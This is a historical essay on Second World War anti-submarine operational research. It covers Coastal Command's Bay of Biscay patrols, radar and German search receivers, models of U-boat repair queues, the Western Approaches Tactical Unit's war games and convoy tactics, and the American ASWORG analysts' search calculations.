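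The flying needed to average one sighting per U-boat crossing does not depend on the number of U-boats, because twice as many boats would produce twice as many sightings from the same flying. If the aircraft searched at random, however, they would sight some boats several times and miss about 37 per cent altogether.

The calculation also assumes what analysts called a "balanced" force, one that could search effectively by day and by night. If aircraft could search only by day, U-boats would surface at night and cross safely.

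### Forecasts and results

The table compares the forecast for metre-wave radar with what happened. The wartime analysts estimated the number of crossings from intelligence, and McCue counted them from German records. The last row uses his monthly figures for the period after the wartime table ends.

| | Flying hours a month | Forecast sightings per 100 crossings | Actual, wartime estimate of crossings | Actual, German records | U-boats sunk in the Bay |
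|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–Sept 1942 | 3,400 | 57 | 43 | 50 | 3 |
| Oct 1942 – Jan 1943 | 3,800 | 63 | 13 | 16 | 1 |
| Feb–July 1943 | 5,500 | 92 | 60 | 62 | 27 |
| Aug 1943 – Jan 1944 | 6,500 | 108 | – | 22 | 13 |

The forecast of U-boat sightings was quite accurate in the summer of 1942. The following winter it was about five times too high, although the aircraft flew slightly more. Sightings recovered in the spring of 1943, then collapsed again in August.

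Some of the recovery came from extra flying. For every thousand hours flown in a month, aircraft sighted about 13 per cent of the crossings in the summer of 1942, 3 per cent in the winter, and 11 per cent from February to July 1943. Centimetre radar thus roughly restored the rate per hour flown that metre-wave radar had achieved before the Germans countered it. The newer radar should have done much better, but many aircraft still had the older sets.

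Codebreaking may also have affected the figures. In January 1942, before the British had an effective way to attack at night, aircraft made five sightings in only 350 hours. Wartime analysts believed there were about nine U-boats in the Bay on average, whereas Dönitz's diary implies about four. McCue suspects that someone inflated the analysts' figure to keep them from guessing that decoded messages were guiding the patrols. However, intelligence estimates were often wrong, and the five sightings could have been luck.

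### The Leigh Light

By December 1941 U-boat crews had learned to surface in the Bay only at night. Metre-wave radar could find a boat in the dark, but it lost the echo about a mile away. The set could not switch from sending to receiving quickly enough to catch an echo from so close, and echoes from the waves also hid the boat. The pilot therefore had to make the last part of the approach without seeing his target.

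Squadron Leader Humphrey Leigh heard about this problem in the autumn of 1940 and, without official backing, designed a searchlight for the Wellington bomber. The RAF's scientists were content with their own system of flares and a small light. Even after Leigh's prototype worked in trials against a British submarine, his superiors preferred a larger light in the aircraft's nose. A pilot could aim the larger light only by turning the whole aircraft, and its glare dazzled its operator. Leigh mounted his light under the belly, so the pilot looked over the beam.

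Joubert opposed Leigh's light for two months before admitting that he had been wrong. In August 1941 Leigh received permission to develop it for production, and Wellingtons carrying it began regular patrols in June 1942. Only about ten aircraft had it that summer. Over those four months, the Command's patrols made about 30 sightings a month, against a forecast of 40.

### The search receiver

In the spring of 1942 the Germans recovered a metre-wave radar from a bomber that had crashed in Tunisia. They adapted a French radio receiver to detect its signals and called it Metox, after one of the firms that made it. U-boats were using it by September. Some still lacked one at the end of the year, but they could cross the bay with a boat that had one.

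A search receiver has a large advantage over the radar it listens for. The radar's signal weakens with the square of the distance to the U-boat, and the echo weakens in the same way on its return. At twice the distance, the signal reaching the U-boat is a quarter as strong, while the echo reaching the aircraft is a sixteenth as strong. The radar partly offsets this disadvantage because it is tuned to exactly the right frequency and points in the right direction.

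McCue estimates that in practice Metox could detect an aircraft about 15 miles away, while the aircraft's radar could detect a surfaced U-boat at about five miles. At 150 knots the aircraft needed four minutes to cover the ten-mile difference, and a U-boat could submerge in about half a minute.

Receivers also gave false alarms, and a U-boat that dived at every faint signal could not recharge its batteries and took longer to cross the bay. But an aircraft lost little by investigating a false contact, since it had to stay on patrol anyway. This may explain why German decoys, such as balloons trailing strips of foil, had little success. Walton adds that the balloon decoys of the winter of 1943–44 were made for metre-wave radar, which centimetre sets had by then replaced.

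Sternhell and Thorndike have no doubt that receivers were the main reason sightings fell in the winter of 1942–43. But winter also brought shorter days and worse flying weather, and Metox apparently gave U-boats little help outside the Bay. Some Allied analysts therefore looked for other causes.

McCue tried to remove the seasonal effect by subtracting the yearly cycle from the sweep rates and, separately, by fitting the rates to the hours of daylight. Daylight explained only 14 per cent of the variation, and after either adjustment the sweep rate still tended to rise when the British introduced new equipment and fall when the Germans responded. But the evidence covers only two years, and the British tended to introduce equipment in spring and the Germans in autumn, so no statistical adjustment can completely separate the effects of the seasons from those of the equipment.

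The change from January to February 1943 is a simpler test because both months were in winter. Aircraft with centimetre radar, which Metox could not detect, were just coming into service, and sightings rose from 3.2 to 7.3 per thousand hours flown. The January figure rests on only ten sightings, but the timing supports Sternhell and Thorndike's explanation.

### Centimetre radar and the German response

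Centimetre radar worked at a wavelength of about ten centimetres instead of more than a metre. The Germans recovered a set from a bomber that came down near Rotterdam early in 1943, but their air force had it for about six months before the U-boat command connected this type of radar with its losses.

In the meantime the Germans pursued several wrong explanations for how aircraft were finding their boats. They suspected that the Allies were detecting the boats' heat, and the British planted false information to encourage this belief. The paint meant to hide a boat from infrared detectors made it easier to find by radar. A British prisoner told his interrogators that aircraft were homing on radio waves from Metox. German tests found that Metox did give off waves detectable 30 miles away, and early in August Dönitz ordered his boats to switch it off.

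U-boat crews tried Naxos, the first German receiver for centimetre waves, in May 1943. It was so insensitive that it detected nothing, which wrongly suggested that the Allies were not using centimetre radar. A better version arrived in October, but effective receivers did not arrive until April 1944.

Allied crews had prepared for the Germans to detect their radar long before the Germans had a working receiver. They kept the radar sweeping normally after a contact so that the U-boat's operator would not notice that they had found the boat. Some could also reduce the radar's power as they approached so that the aircraft would not seem to be getting closer.

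### Fighting on the surface

U-boats were no longer safe at night because their receivers gave no warning. In April 1943 Dönitz ordered them to submerge at night and surface by day, when their gunners could at least see the aircraft. From June they crossed the bay in groups of three to five to support one another's fire. Dönitz expected an aircraft to carry enough depth charges to attack only one boat.

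The British responded by flying aircraft in loose formation, so a crew that found a group of U-boats could call in the others. According to Walton, U-boats hit about half the aircraft that attacked through their fire. In July and August, when the fire was heaviest, they shot down about 11 per cent.

Aircraft made 88 sightings in the Bay in those two months. If each sighting led to one attack, U-boats would have shot down about ten aircraft. The true figure may be higher because several aircraft sometimes attacked the same group of U-boats. Aircraft sank 18 U-boats in the Bay in the same two months, so the exchange still strongly favoured the Allies.

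McCue's monthly figures, which come from a boat-by-boat list of losses, show 29 sinkings in the Bay from May to August 1943, one of them Italian. Walton reports 45 U-boats lost during the period when they fought back. That is close to McCue's total of 44 for the 25 months from January 1942, so Walton may have attributed losses from a longer period to the summer of 1943.

McCue also compares the labour each side used. A flying hour took about 33 man-hours, including maintenance, and the aircraft flew 104,080 hours to sink the 44 boats, or about 78,000 man-hours per boat. Building a U-boat took between 250,000 and 800,000 man-hours, depending on the type. He leaves out the labour of building aircraft because few crashed. That reason is less convincing for the summer of 1943, but counting ten or twenty lost aircraft would probably not reverse the result.

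### Submerging along the Spanish coast

In July 1943 Dönitz again ordered maximum submergence, a policy he had tried a year earlier and dropped. In August he recalled some boats that had just sailed and delayed others. Those that crossed had to keep to Spanish territorial waters and surface only at night. Crossings fell from 77 in July to 43 in August. Sightings fell from 81 to seven, although the aircraft flew 7,000 hours.

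Sightings fell from 105 per 100 crossings to 16, and averaged only 22 from August to January. The change in surface time cannot explain a fall this large. By the wartime calculation, a boat that submerged as much as possible still spent 13 hours on the surface, compared with 21 for one that surfaced half the time, which should have reduced sightings per crossing by about 40 per cent. The detour along the Spanish coast probably also contributed to the fall, because the formula assumes that aircraft search the water the boats are using.

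*Offensive Search* concludes that the best periods in the Bay matched predictions, but the U-boats quickly found the weak points. Planners could calculate how many hours they needed against a particular German tactic, but not how long the Germans would keep using it.

### The dispute over bombers

Blackett and Williams proposed a much larger offensive in the Bay, and the Americans had a proposal of their own. Sir Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, and Harris of Bomber Command resisted diverting bombers from the bombing of Germany to the Bay. Even Slessor, whose Coastal Command would have gained the aircraft, objected to making strategy "by slide rule".

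Sir Archibald Sinclair, the secretary of state for air, was reluctant to give up 55 bombers for the Bay. According to Walton, he argued that losing them would weaken the bombing of Germany, which the British had promised to Stalin. He also expected German fighters to protect the U-boats. Walton writes that the ORS overcame this resistance by showing that the offensive would destroy 20 to 25 per cent of the U-boats leaving the Biscay ports. The German air force never gave Dönitz enough aircraft to contest the Bay.

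The ORS forecast was nearly right for the offensive's most successful months. From May to August 1943, German records show about 300 crossings, and aircraft sank 29 boats, or nearly one in ten. A round trip took two crossings, so a boat's chance of being lost in the Bay on each trip was about 18 per cent. Over the whole 25 months, that chance was under 5 per cent. Flying in the Bay doubled between April and July, so more aircraft were available, but the increase alone does not show that the forecast persuaded anyone.

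The American analysts Philip Morse and George Kimball compared the alternatives by estimating how many merchant ships 100 sorties would save. McCue recalculated their results for the second half of 1942 using Sternhell and Thorndike's higher figure for ships sunk per U-boat per month at sea.

| Use of 100 sorties | Ships saved, Morse and Kimball | Ships saved, McCue's revision |
|---|---|---|
| Escorting convoys known to be threatened | 30 | 30 |
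| Patrolling the Bay of Biscay | 5 | 10 |
| Escorting convoys without knowing which are threatened | 3 | 3 |
| Bombing the Biscay ports | 1 | 2 |

Morse and Kimball assumed that 100 sorties in the Bay, or about 1,000 flying hours, sank half a U-boat. McCue's table of losses shows only four sinkings in about 23,000 hours in that half-year, or a sixth of a U-boat per 1,000 hours. At that rate, Morse and Kimball's estimate for the Bay falls from five ships saved to between two and three, no better than ordinary convoy escort. By the summer of 1943, aircraft were sinking about one U-boat per 1,000 hours because both their radar and their attacks had improved.

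Escorting threatened convoys was a much better use of aircraft, according to the table, but it needed only a limited number of them. Sternhell and Thorndike estimate that a convoy was under threat on about 20 days a month. Flying four sorties a day, which had cut losses by about 65 per cent, would therefore take 80 sorties a month, and forty aircraft could fly 200. But aircraft reached threatened convoys on less than half of those days, so the cut in losses would be only about 30 per cent.

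The benefit of an offensive depended on how long the war would last. Sternhell and Thorndike imagine an enemy with 100 submarines, half of them at sea, who builds five a month and loses five a month to warships. If 40 aircraft sight every submarine that crosses the bay, and one sighting in ten leads to a sinking, the enemy at first loses ten boats a month. The fleet then shrinks to 50 boats, where losses again equal production.

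Halving the fleet takes a long time, however. With N for the number of submarines and t for the months since the offensive began:

**N = 50 + 50e^(−0.1t)**

The average reduction in the U-boat fleet is only about 12 per cent over the first six months, but about a third over 30 months. Escorting convoys saves ships at once, so a planner who expected a short war should have favoured escort, while one who expected a long war might favour the Bay offensive, particularly if many threatened convoys were out of reach.

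These estimates could not settle Sinclair's objection because they compared only ways of saving ships. The dispute with Bomber Command was about how to weigh saving ships against damaging German cities and industry, and against keeping a promise to an ally. Slessor's complaint about the slide rule therefore had some force, but the estimates remained just as useful for comparing maritime uses of aircraft.

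The services also disagreed about who should get centimetre radar first. Some officers wanted it for submarine patrols, partly because a set that came down at sea was less likely to fall into German hands. They lost the argument, and almost immediately a bomber carrying a set came down near Rotterdam and the Germans recovered it.

### The queue for repairs

The number of U-boats sunk in the Bay does not measure how many ships the offensive saved. Sinking a boat prevented future attacks only if the boat would soon have returned to sea, and many boats that reached France spent months waiting for repairs.

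Morse and Kimball had built a model of how U-boats circulated between the Atlantic and their bases. Let A be the number at sea, B the number in port, I the monthly change in the whole fleet from building and losses, and L the number leaving port each month:

**dA/dt = I − KA + L**

**dB/dt = KA − L**

K is the share of boats at sea that return each month, which they put at a half. The number leaving depends on how fast the bases can repair boats:

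**L = M(1 − e^(−B/M))**

M is the largest number of boats the bases can repair in a month, about 50. Morse and Kimball do not explain where this formula came from, but McCue suggests a derivation. If the kind of work each damaged boat needs is random, some workshops get several boats at once while others get none. The formula gives about 32 departures a month with 50 boats in port, but only about 43 with 100. McCue found that departures recorded in Dönitz's diary followed this curve reasonably well.

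According to the model, damaging the repair bases would reduce the number of U-boats at sea more quickly than damaging the yards that built them. The model did not account for how hard the bases would be to damage. Morse and Kimball themselves estimated that 1,100 bombing sorties against the bases reduced the U-boats' time at sea by only about 15 boat-months and sank nothing.

### McCue's estimate of the ships saved

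McCue extended this model to include new boats arriving from Germany, attacks on merchant ships, losses to escorts, losses in the Bay, and refuelling at sea by tanker U-boats. He ran it for the 25 months from January 1942. It gives 1,703 merchant ships sunk, compared with the actual 1,650. He then changed one thing at a time:

| Change | Difference in merchant ships sunk |
|---|---|
| No Bay patrols, U-boats submerge as before | +26 |
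| No Bay patrols, U-boats cross on the surface | +145 |
| Patrols as before, U-boats always cross on the surface | +115 |
| Patrols as before, U-boats always submerge as much as possible | −139 |
| Working centimetre receiver in April 1943 instead of October | +7 |
| No tanker U-boats | −484 |
| Twice as many tanker U-boats | +347 |

The fourth row is based on McCue's totals of 1,568 and 1,707. He prints the difference as 39, which appears to be a slip.

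Sinking boats in the Bay accounts for only 26 of the ships saved, because boats that reached port had to queue for repairs. McCue assumes that the bases could prepare at most 40 boats a month for the North Atlantic, and in his model about 100 were in port early in 1943. By the repair formula, one additional damaged boat reaching port would then have added only about 0.08 departures a month. The figure of 26 may itself be too high, because in the model more than 80 boats are sunk in the Bay, while the records show 44.

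The patrols saved the other 119 ships by making U-boats cross the bay slowly. A boat that submerged as much as possible needed 125 hours for a crossing that took 30 hours on the surface at 10 knots. It lost almost four days each way that it could have spent looking for ships.

The comparison also suggests that Dönitz overreacted to the patrols. If his boats had always crossed on the surface, they would have suffered more losses in the Bay but sunk 115 more ships. However, the model leaves out the effect of those losses on the men. It treats a new crew as equal to an experienced one, but *Offensive Search* reports that the U-boats became very unaggressive after the heavy losses of 1943, even though the fleet had hardly shrunk.

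The totals for ships sailing alone are the weakest part of the model. They make up about four fifths of all the sinkings, and McCue obtained them by fitting a curve to the actual losses. About 85 of the 145 ships in the second row were sailing alone. In the model, removing all convoy escorts adds only 80 sinkings, which would make the Bay patrols more valuable than all the escorts in the Atlantic combined. That can't be right, because the model assumes that a U-boat sinks as many ships from an escorted convoy as from an unescorted one.

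Tanker U-boats made the largest difference. Each could refuel about ten boats, which saved them a total of 20 crossings of the Bay and kept them out of the repair queue for another month. From June 1943 the US Navy used decoded messages to find and sink the tankers, which is why McCue calls codebreaking the most potent tool of the Bay search. The 484 ships in the table overstate what codebreaking achieved, because that figure is the model's estimate of everything the tankers contributed over two years, and for much of that time the tankers were still at sea.

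## The Western Approaches Tactical Unit and its war games

The scientists at Coastal Command and the Admiralty worked mostly from records of patrols, attacks and losses. They could use these to calculate how many ships an extra escort saved, but the records were little help to an escort commander who saw a ship explode at night and had to decide at once where to send his warships. From early 1942 the Royal Navy used a game played on a floor in Liverpool to study that decision and teach officers how to make it.

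The Western Approaches Tactical Unit worked on the top floor of Derby House, the headquarters that directed the convoy escorts. Carlson (2025), in *Western Approaches Tactical Unit*, writes that its main job was to teach escort officers to protect a convoy using few ships. The unit also analysed and developed tactics, but he thinks later accounts have exaggerated that part of its work.

### The unit and its staff

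Vice Admiral Cecil Usborne, a retired officer who advised the head of the Navy, worried that the Navy had no established doctrine for fighting U-boats. Commander Frederic Walker, an anti-submarine specialist, had written his own doctrine, but Usborne was uneasy about his methods. Walker's group had escorted Convoy HG 76 and sunk four U-boats for the loss of two merchant ships, a destroyer and the escort carrier *Audacity*. Carlson calls this the first clear victory of an escort group over a wolf pack, but Usborne feared that Walker had been lucky.

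Usborne picked Gilbert Roberts to run the new unit. Roberts had taught with war games at the Navy's Tactical School in Portsmouth from 1935 to 1937, and the Navy had discharged him in 1938 because he had tuberculosis. He was a gunnery specialist with very little experience of hunting submarines. Sir Percy Noble, then commander of the Western Approaches, told him to carry on but "don't bother me, I am busy", according to Lloyd's *Tactics and Operational Research in the Battle of the Atlantic in WWII* (2021).

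Most naval officers were at sea, so the staff came largely from the Women's Royal Naval Service (Wrens). Historic UK's *Wrens, Wargames and the Battle of the Atlantic* lists the first staff as Roberts, two other retired officers, four Wren officers and four Wren ratings. The Wrens were between 17 and 21 and had been chosen for their mathematical ability. Jean Laidlaw, one of the officers and a chartered accountant, gathered and analysed statistics on how the unit's tactics performed. The University of Liverpool says Roberts was disappointed that his team consisted mostly of young women, but Carlson considers them essential to the unit's success.

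### How a game worked

The board was a floor of plain brown linoleum with a grid painted on it. Roberts based his rules on the Royal Navy's war-game rules of 1921 and 1929. Up to 24 people could play, according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia.

The directing staff set out a convoy and its escorts on the floor, then attacked it with U-boats. The players acted as escort commanders, each standing as if on the bridge of his ship and looking through a peephole that showed him only part of the floor. The Wrens passed him reports of events as if they were happening around him. When he had decided what to do, they plotted his move and shifted the model ships and U-boats.

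The peepholes mattered because a commander at sea never saw the whole battle. A player who could see every U-boat on the floor would have learned to respond to information he would not have in combat.

A hypothetical game in which each move stands for two minutes gives an idea of the pace:

| | Speed (knots) | Distance in one move (yards) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow convoy | 7 | 470 |
| Escort searching with asdic | 15 | 1,010 |
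| U-boat on the surface | 17 | 1,150 |
| U-boat submerged | 4 | 270 |

An escort commander who waited one move for another report would let a surfaced U-boat get more than half a mile farther away. If he forced it to dive, it would cover less than a quarter of that distance in one move.

Roberts summed up at the end. Carlson describes him as a theatrical speaker and an excellent teacher who held the attention of very tired officers.

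### Were the U-boats inside the convoy?

Roberts began by asking escort commanders what happened when U-boats attacked. He concluded that the boats were slipping between the columns of merchant ships and firing at very close range, which Lloyd puts at 250 metres or less. Some certainly did this, including Otto Kretschmer, one of the most successful U-boat commanders, who attacked from inside convoys from 1940 until an escort captured him in 1941.

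It was harder to tell how many others were doing the same, because at night an attack from inside a convoy looked much like one from outside. One possible clue was torpedo range. Electric torpedoes ran about 5,500 yards, so a U-boat outside an escort screen three miles from the convoy could not reach the merchant ships with them. Steam-driven torpedoes could run 13,000 yards and would easily reach.

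Even an electric torpedo hit did not prove that the U-boat was between the columns. A convoy of ten columns 1,000 yards apart was 9,000 yards wide, and a U-boat 1,000 yards off its side could hit a ship in the middle with an electric torpedo.

Roberts's memoirs contain four assumptions about the U-boats: that they used a particular type of torpedo, would not fire from outside the escorts, fired from between the columns, and submerged afterwards. Carlson finds that German documents and the biographies of U-boat commanders contradict all four. That seems too strong for firing from between the columns, since Kretschmer and others did this. More likely, Roberts mistook the method of a few exceptional commanders for the normal one. By 1942 many of those commanders were dead or captured, and Lloyd and colleagues write that their replacements increasingly lacked the skill to copy them.

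### Raspberry

In the usual account, which Lloyd gives, Roberts reasoned that a U-boat inside the convoy would have to dive to escape, and that the convoy would then leave it behind. The escorts should therefore race to the rear and zigzag towards the convoy, searching with asdic, until they met the U-boat coming the other way.

The geometry favours this plan if the U-boat behaves as expected. A column of four ships 800 yards apart is 2,400 yards long. If a U-boat dives at the front of a 7-knot convoy and stops, the last ship passes over it after about ten minutes. If it follows the convoy at 4 knots, the last ship passes after about 24 minutes. Asdic rarely detected a submerged boat more than about 2,000 metres away, so two escorts side by side could at best barely cover the width of a ten-column convoy. Six escorts spread around the convoy's 30-mile perimeter would leave more than half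 of it uncovered.

A U-boat could have spoiled the plan by running submerged at 8 knots, because its batteries would have lasted long enough for it to stay under the convoy while the escorts searched behind the convoy.

Carlson found that the story differs from the Navy's published version of Raspberry. In the Atlantic Convoy Instructions, the Navy's orders to escorts, Raspberry sent escorts all round the convoy to search inward, first with asdic. The manoeuvre in Roberts's memoirs is closer to Artichoke, which was for daytime attacks by submerged U-boats. Mark Williams repeated the mistake in his 1979 biography of Roberts, which Lloyd cites.

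Carlson also finds that Raspberry was largely a revision of Buttercup, Walker's response to a night attack. In Buttercup, the escorts searched one side of the convoy by eye and then with asdic, to force the U-boat to submerge. Raspberry covered the whole perimeter, started the escorts farther out and began with the asdic search. Commander Wemyss, writing in 1948, already described Buttercup as the forerunner of the drills the tactical school passed on to ships at sea.

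Carlson dates the briefing of Usborne on Raspberry to early April 1942 and its first apparent use, by the escorts of Convoy OS 28, to May. In the popular story, Roberts and the Wrens produced it almost immediately. Laidlaw chose the name, as a rude noise directed at Hitler. A commander could start the manoeuvre by saying one word over the radio. When Roberts interrogated Admiral Godt, Dönitz's deputy, in 1945, Godt told him that the Germans had known the word but not what it meant, and that they had no equivalent of Roberts's unit.

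### Later tactics

The Navy cancelled Raspberry in May 1943 and replaced it with Banana. The table gives the purpose of some of the unit's best-known tactics, with their origins as Carlson traces them:

| Tactic | U-boat behaviour it answered | Origin | Main feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry | Night attack on the convoy | Walker's Buttercup | Search all round, asdic first |
| Banana | Night attack on the convoy | Buttercup and Raspberry | Search all round, by eye first |
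| Pineapple | Approach from ahead at night, before an attack | A Canadian manoeuvre called Major Hoople | Search on one side, mainly by eye |
| Beta Search | Diving after an escort had sighted it | Alpha Search, probably Walker's | Zigzag search after a delayed turn |
| Step Aside | Firing a homing torpedo at an escort | Civilian engineers at a government research department | Change of course, then slow speed |

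Roberts called the Alpha Search ill conceived and objected to its zigzag pattern. Yet the Beta Search used the same pattern and differed only in that the escort waited before turning towards the U-boat, presumably so that its crew would take longer to realise they had been seen.

Step Aside was a tactic for evading the acoustic torpedo that U-boats first used in September 1943, against Convoys ONS 18 and ON 202. The torpedo homed on the propeller noise of ships moving at 10 to 18 knots. An escort using Step Aside turned away from the torpedo's likely path, then steamed for three minutes at about 17 knots, covering roughly 1,700 yards, before slowing to 7 or 8 knots.

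Roberts claimed that his unit designed this tactic and had it signalled to ships in less than a day. Carlson attributes the tactic to the civilian engineers and finds that the first draft went out on 27 September, eight days after the battle began. He also thinks the tactic worked mainly because slow propellers made too little noise for the torpedo to follow. The change of course may even have been risky, because the torpedo listened in two beams, one about 30 degrees to each side, rather than in a single beam straight ahead as the Allies believed.

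According to Roberts, no escort that carried out Step Aside properly was hit afterwards. By the end of the war, acoustic torpedoes had hit nearly two dozen escorts. No number of hits could disprove Roberts's claim, because he could always say the escort had made a mistake.

### Admiral Horton's defeat

In the best-known story about the unit, Admiral Sir Max Horton, who replaced Noble in November 1942, played a U-boat commander against Janet Okell, a Wren rating who had been 19 when the unit opened, and lost five times in a row. Carlson notes that Rear Admiral Chalmers tells the story differently in his 1954 biography of Horton. He suspects that Roberts, the umpire, arranged the result.

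The accusation is hard to prove, but even five fair wins would be weak evidence of how the tactic would work against U-boats at sea. An umpire in such a game has to decide whether an escort makes contact and whether an attack succeeds. If Horton lost because of those decisions, the result showed how good Roberts thought the tactic was.

The story also illustrates a problem with most accounts of the unit. Roberts wrote his memoirs mainly in the middle and late 1960s, when he was about 65 and in poor health. Both books about the unit, by Mark Williams and by Simon Parkin in 2020, rely heavily on those memoirs, and many articles rely on the books, so agreement among these accounts is weak evidence. Carlson is most convincing where he compares the memoirs with manoeuvres printed in wartime Admiralty files. He offers less support for his views of Roberts's motives, such as the suggestion that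 a bruised ego affected the memoirs.

### Training and results

The unit's training is much better established than its inventions. About 5,000 officers took its one-week course between March 1942 and July 1945. That is about 28 a week, which is reasonably consistent with a room for 24 players.

Most of the officers who attended the unit needed its training. Before the war the Navy had trained only a small number of anti-submarine specialists, and ambitious officers avoided the work. Most of the escorts' captains and first officers were reservists, or came from Commonwealth and Allied navies, and had no formal education in anti-submarine warfare. Escorts rarely had a chance to practise together at sea. Sir Peter Gretton, an escort commander, said the unit "made a number of very stupid officers really THINK".

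It is much harder to show that the course or the tactics reduced losses. Sky History calls the battle for Convoy ONS 5 in May 1943 a "complete vindication" of the unit's tactics. But radar also contributed much to the escorts' success there, and the Navy cancelled Raspberry the same month. The result of one battle is not enough to separate the effects of training, tactics and radar.

Convoy TM 1, however, lost seven of its nine tankers to U-boats in January 1943, eight months after the first use of Raspberry. Only two of its four escorts had working radar, and the board of inquiry blamed the weakness of the escort. Search patterns were of little use to commanders who had too few ships to carry them out.

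A better test would compare escort groups whose commanders had taken the course with groups whose commanders had not, in the same months and waters. That would have been easiest in 1942. Later, more officers had taken the course, but good radar and air cover were also more common, which would make the course's effect harder to isolate.

The unit may have had a larger effect on how many escorts the convoys got. Lloyd writes that its games showed the value of support groups (warships free to go to any convoy in trouble), and that Horton used this to persuade Churchill to assign 15 more warships to the role at the end of March 1943. The games were probably only part of the case for more escorts, because losses that month made the need obvious.

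### What games could find and records could not

Statistical analysis requires many instances of an event, and there were no Raspberry searches to count when Roberts briefed Usborne on the manoeuvre. In a game, officers could try a new manoeuvre against the same attack several times in a day without losing ships. The staff could also see the U-boat's position throughout, which escorts' reports from a real battle seldom revealed.

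But a bad tactic could succeed in a game if the simulated U-boats behaved unrealistically. If U-boats always dive after firing, it makes sense to search with asdic first. Ten minutes after diving, a boat moving at 4 knots is within an area of about 1.4 square miles. A boat that stays on the surface at 17 knots could be anywhere within about 25 square miles, and asdic would not detect it. Carlson does not say why Banana put the search by eye first again, but it would have been a good reason if U-boats were in fact staying on the surface.

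Records could correct some of these mistakes. Lloyd and colleagues traced ten U-boats through 17 patrols between November 1942 and June 1943. The boats carried 238 torpedoes and fired only 12 per cent of them. Another 47 per cent were aboard boats in packs that attacked convoys, but were never fired. A game in which every U-boat pressed home its attack would have greatly exaggerated the danger from a pack.

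Records were no help with attacks the Germans had not tried. In 1943 an Admiralty scientist warned that U-boats could attack in flotillas under a commander on the spot. A flotilla would break through the escorts at one point ahead of the convoy, pass through the columns and leave at the rear. Lloyd and colleagues point out that the natural response was to put most of the escorts in front. A game could have tested both moves if the person playing the U-boats had been free to attack in ways Roberts did not expect.

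## The American anti-submarine research group

When U-boats began sinking ships off the American coast in early 1942, the US Navy had no equivalent of the ORS. According to CNA, a research organisation that traces its history to the Navy's wartime analysts, nobody in the American government or scientific community had the job of analysing the U-boat campaign.

Captain Wilder Baker commanded the Atlantic Fleet's new anti-submarine unit in Boston. He had spent two months in Britain, where he met Blackett, according to HistoryNet. In March 1942 he asked Philip Morse, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had worked on underwater sound, to set up a similar group. Morse started on 1 April.

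Baker explained his reasons in a letter of 16 March. He had found the British analyses invaluable but was uneasy about accepting their conclusions when the Americans could not test them on their own data. His officers could judge a single attack from a good report, but they lacked the mathematical training to analyse large numbers of attacks. He wanted running totals of flying hours, sightings, attacks and sinkings, and asked for five statisticians and five analysts. He planned to keep the two teams separate to protect the research from routine work. The ORS had solved the same problem by refusing to do routine statistics.

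Many leading physicists already had other war work, but within two months Morse had recruited half a dozen of them from their projects. The Navy showed the recruits a room full of action reports. Before reading them, the recruits spent a week calculating how many U-boats aircraft should be finding, then compared the result with what pilots had reported. The figures differed, and Morse recalled, "We believed our theory, we didn't believe the reports." HistoryNet places this episode after the group moved to Washington in June, but the group's first report on search is dated 1 May, so it probably happened in Boston. Trusting the theory was risky, because a shortage of sightings could also mean that the U-boats were submerged, as the analysts later concluded off Morocco.

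### Analysts at the bases

In Washington the group became ASWORG and joined the headquarters of Admiral Ernest King, who commanded the US Fleet. Its members were civilians working under a government research contract with Columbia University. Morse remembered that the officers never seemed to know whether to ask them to do things or order them to.

In June 1942 the group sent analysts to the Navy's coastal headquarters in Miami and New York. CNA calls the Miami posting a precedent, because sending civilian experts to military commands was still a delicate matter. Others went to Newfoundland, Trinidad, Brazil, Casablanca and London. Field work took up more than half the group's effort in the first year and more than a third over the whole war. The analysts rotated between the bases and Washington, where one man, always recently back from the field, made sure the others got the information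 they needed at the bases.

An analyst at Casablanca helped plan a barrier of aircraft and destroyers across the Strait of Gibraltar. Some of the aircraft carried detectors that sensed the disturbance a submerged submarine makes in the earth's magnetic field. The group said that the barrier trapped three submarines and kept many more out of the Mediterranean, though the second claim is much harder to check.

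The analysts worked mainly from attack reports, which rarely showed how the submarine had moved, so they could compare only the overall success of different methods. From mid-1943 they also worked at a Navy test unit, where they could control the conditions. *Attacks by Surface Craft* reports that, on a mechanical simulator, the average error of a ship's depth-charge attack rose from 55 yards against a stationary submarine to 124 yards against one moving at 7 knots.

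The group recorded every attack on a punched card, which IBM machines could sort and count. Clerks updated the files on attacks and merchant losses every day. Between December 1943 and the autumn of 1945 the machine section used about 415,000 cards and produced almost 4,900 tables and lists.

In July 1943 the group moved to the Tenth Fleet, the new headquarters for all the Navy's anti-submarine work. Its analysts could still exchange memoranda on subjects the Tenth Fleet had approved, but they could no longer send their findings directly to a wide audience. This reduced the risk of conflicting advice and leaks but also gave headquarters the power to hold findings back.

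The Navy put many of the group's recommendations into its tactical publications without naming the group. Sternhell and Thorndike also chose not to assign credit in their 1946 report. The work came from British and American research groups, the services and civilian agencies, and much of it existed only in letters, informal notes and conversations. As a result, it is often impossible to say whose idea a particular tactic was.

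By August 1945 the group had about seventy scientists, nearly three times as many as the ORS at its largest, and cost about $800,000 a year. The Americans had started with British methods and data. Their London office obtained complete records of sightings and radar contacts by British aircraft, and the theorists in Washington used these records to develop their theory of search. The main additions the Americans made were that theory, the punched-card files, and a central office that could move analysts between commands.

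### The hunt after a lost contact

A ship that attacked a U-boat often lost sonar contact with it. The captain then had to decide whether to stay and search, and the analysts wanted to know how quickly his chances of finding it again fell.

*Offensive Search* treats the U-boat as equally likely to be anywhere in a circle that grows with time. Suppose its position is uncertain by a miles when contact is lost, and it then moves at v knots in an unknown direction. If these two uncertainties combine like independent errors, the radius after t hours is √(a² + v²t²). If ships with a combined sweep rate of Q start a random search after T hours, their chance of ever finding the boat is:

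**P = 1 − exp{−(Q/πav) × [π/2 − arctan(vT/a)]}**

The chance of finding the U-boat never reaches 100 per cent, however long the ships search, because the circle it could be in keeps growing. The table assumes an initial uncertainty of one mile, a U-boat moving at 3 knots, and a sweep rate of five square miles an hour for each ship.

| Delay before the search starts | Two ships | Four ships |
|---|---|---|
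| None | 81% | 96% |
| 10 minutes | 69% | 90% |
| 22 minutes | 54% | 79% |
| 60 minutes | 29% | 49% |
| 90 minutes | 21% | 37% |

Two ships that start after 22 minutes do better than four that start after an hour, so a captain with one other ship should not wait for reinforcements.

The two-ship figures for 22 and 90 minutes are close to the success rates of the real searches, but there were only 31 real searches. If delay made no difference, the prompt searches would still do this much better by chance about one time in eight. The ships that arrived late may also have faced worse conditions. The argument for speed therefore rests more on the geometry than on the search records.

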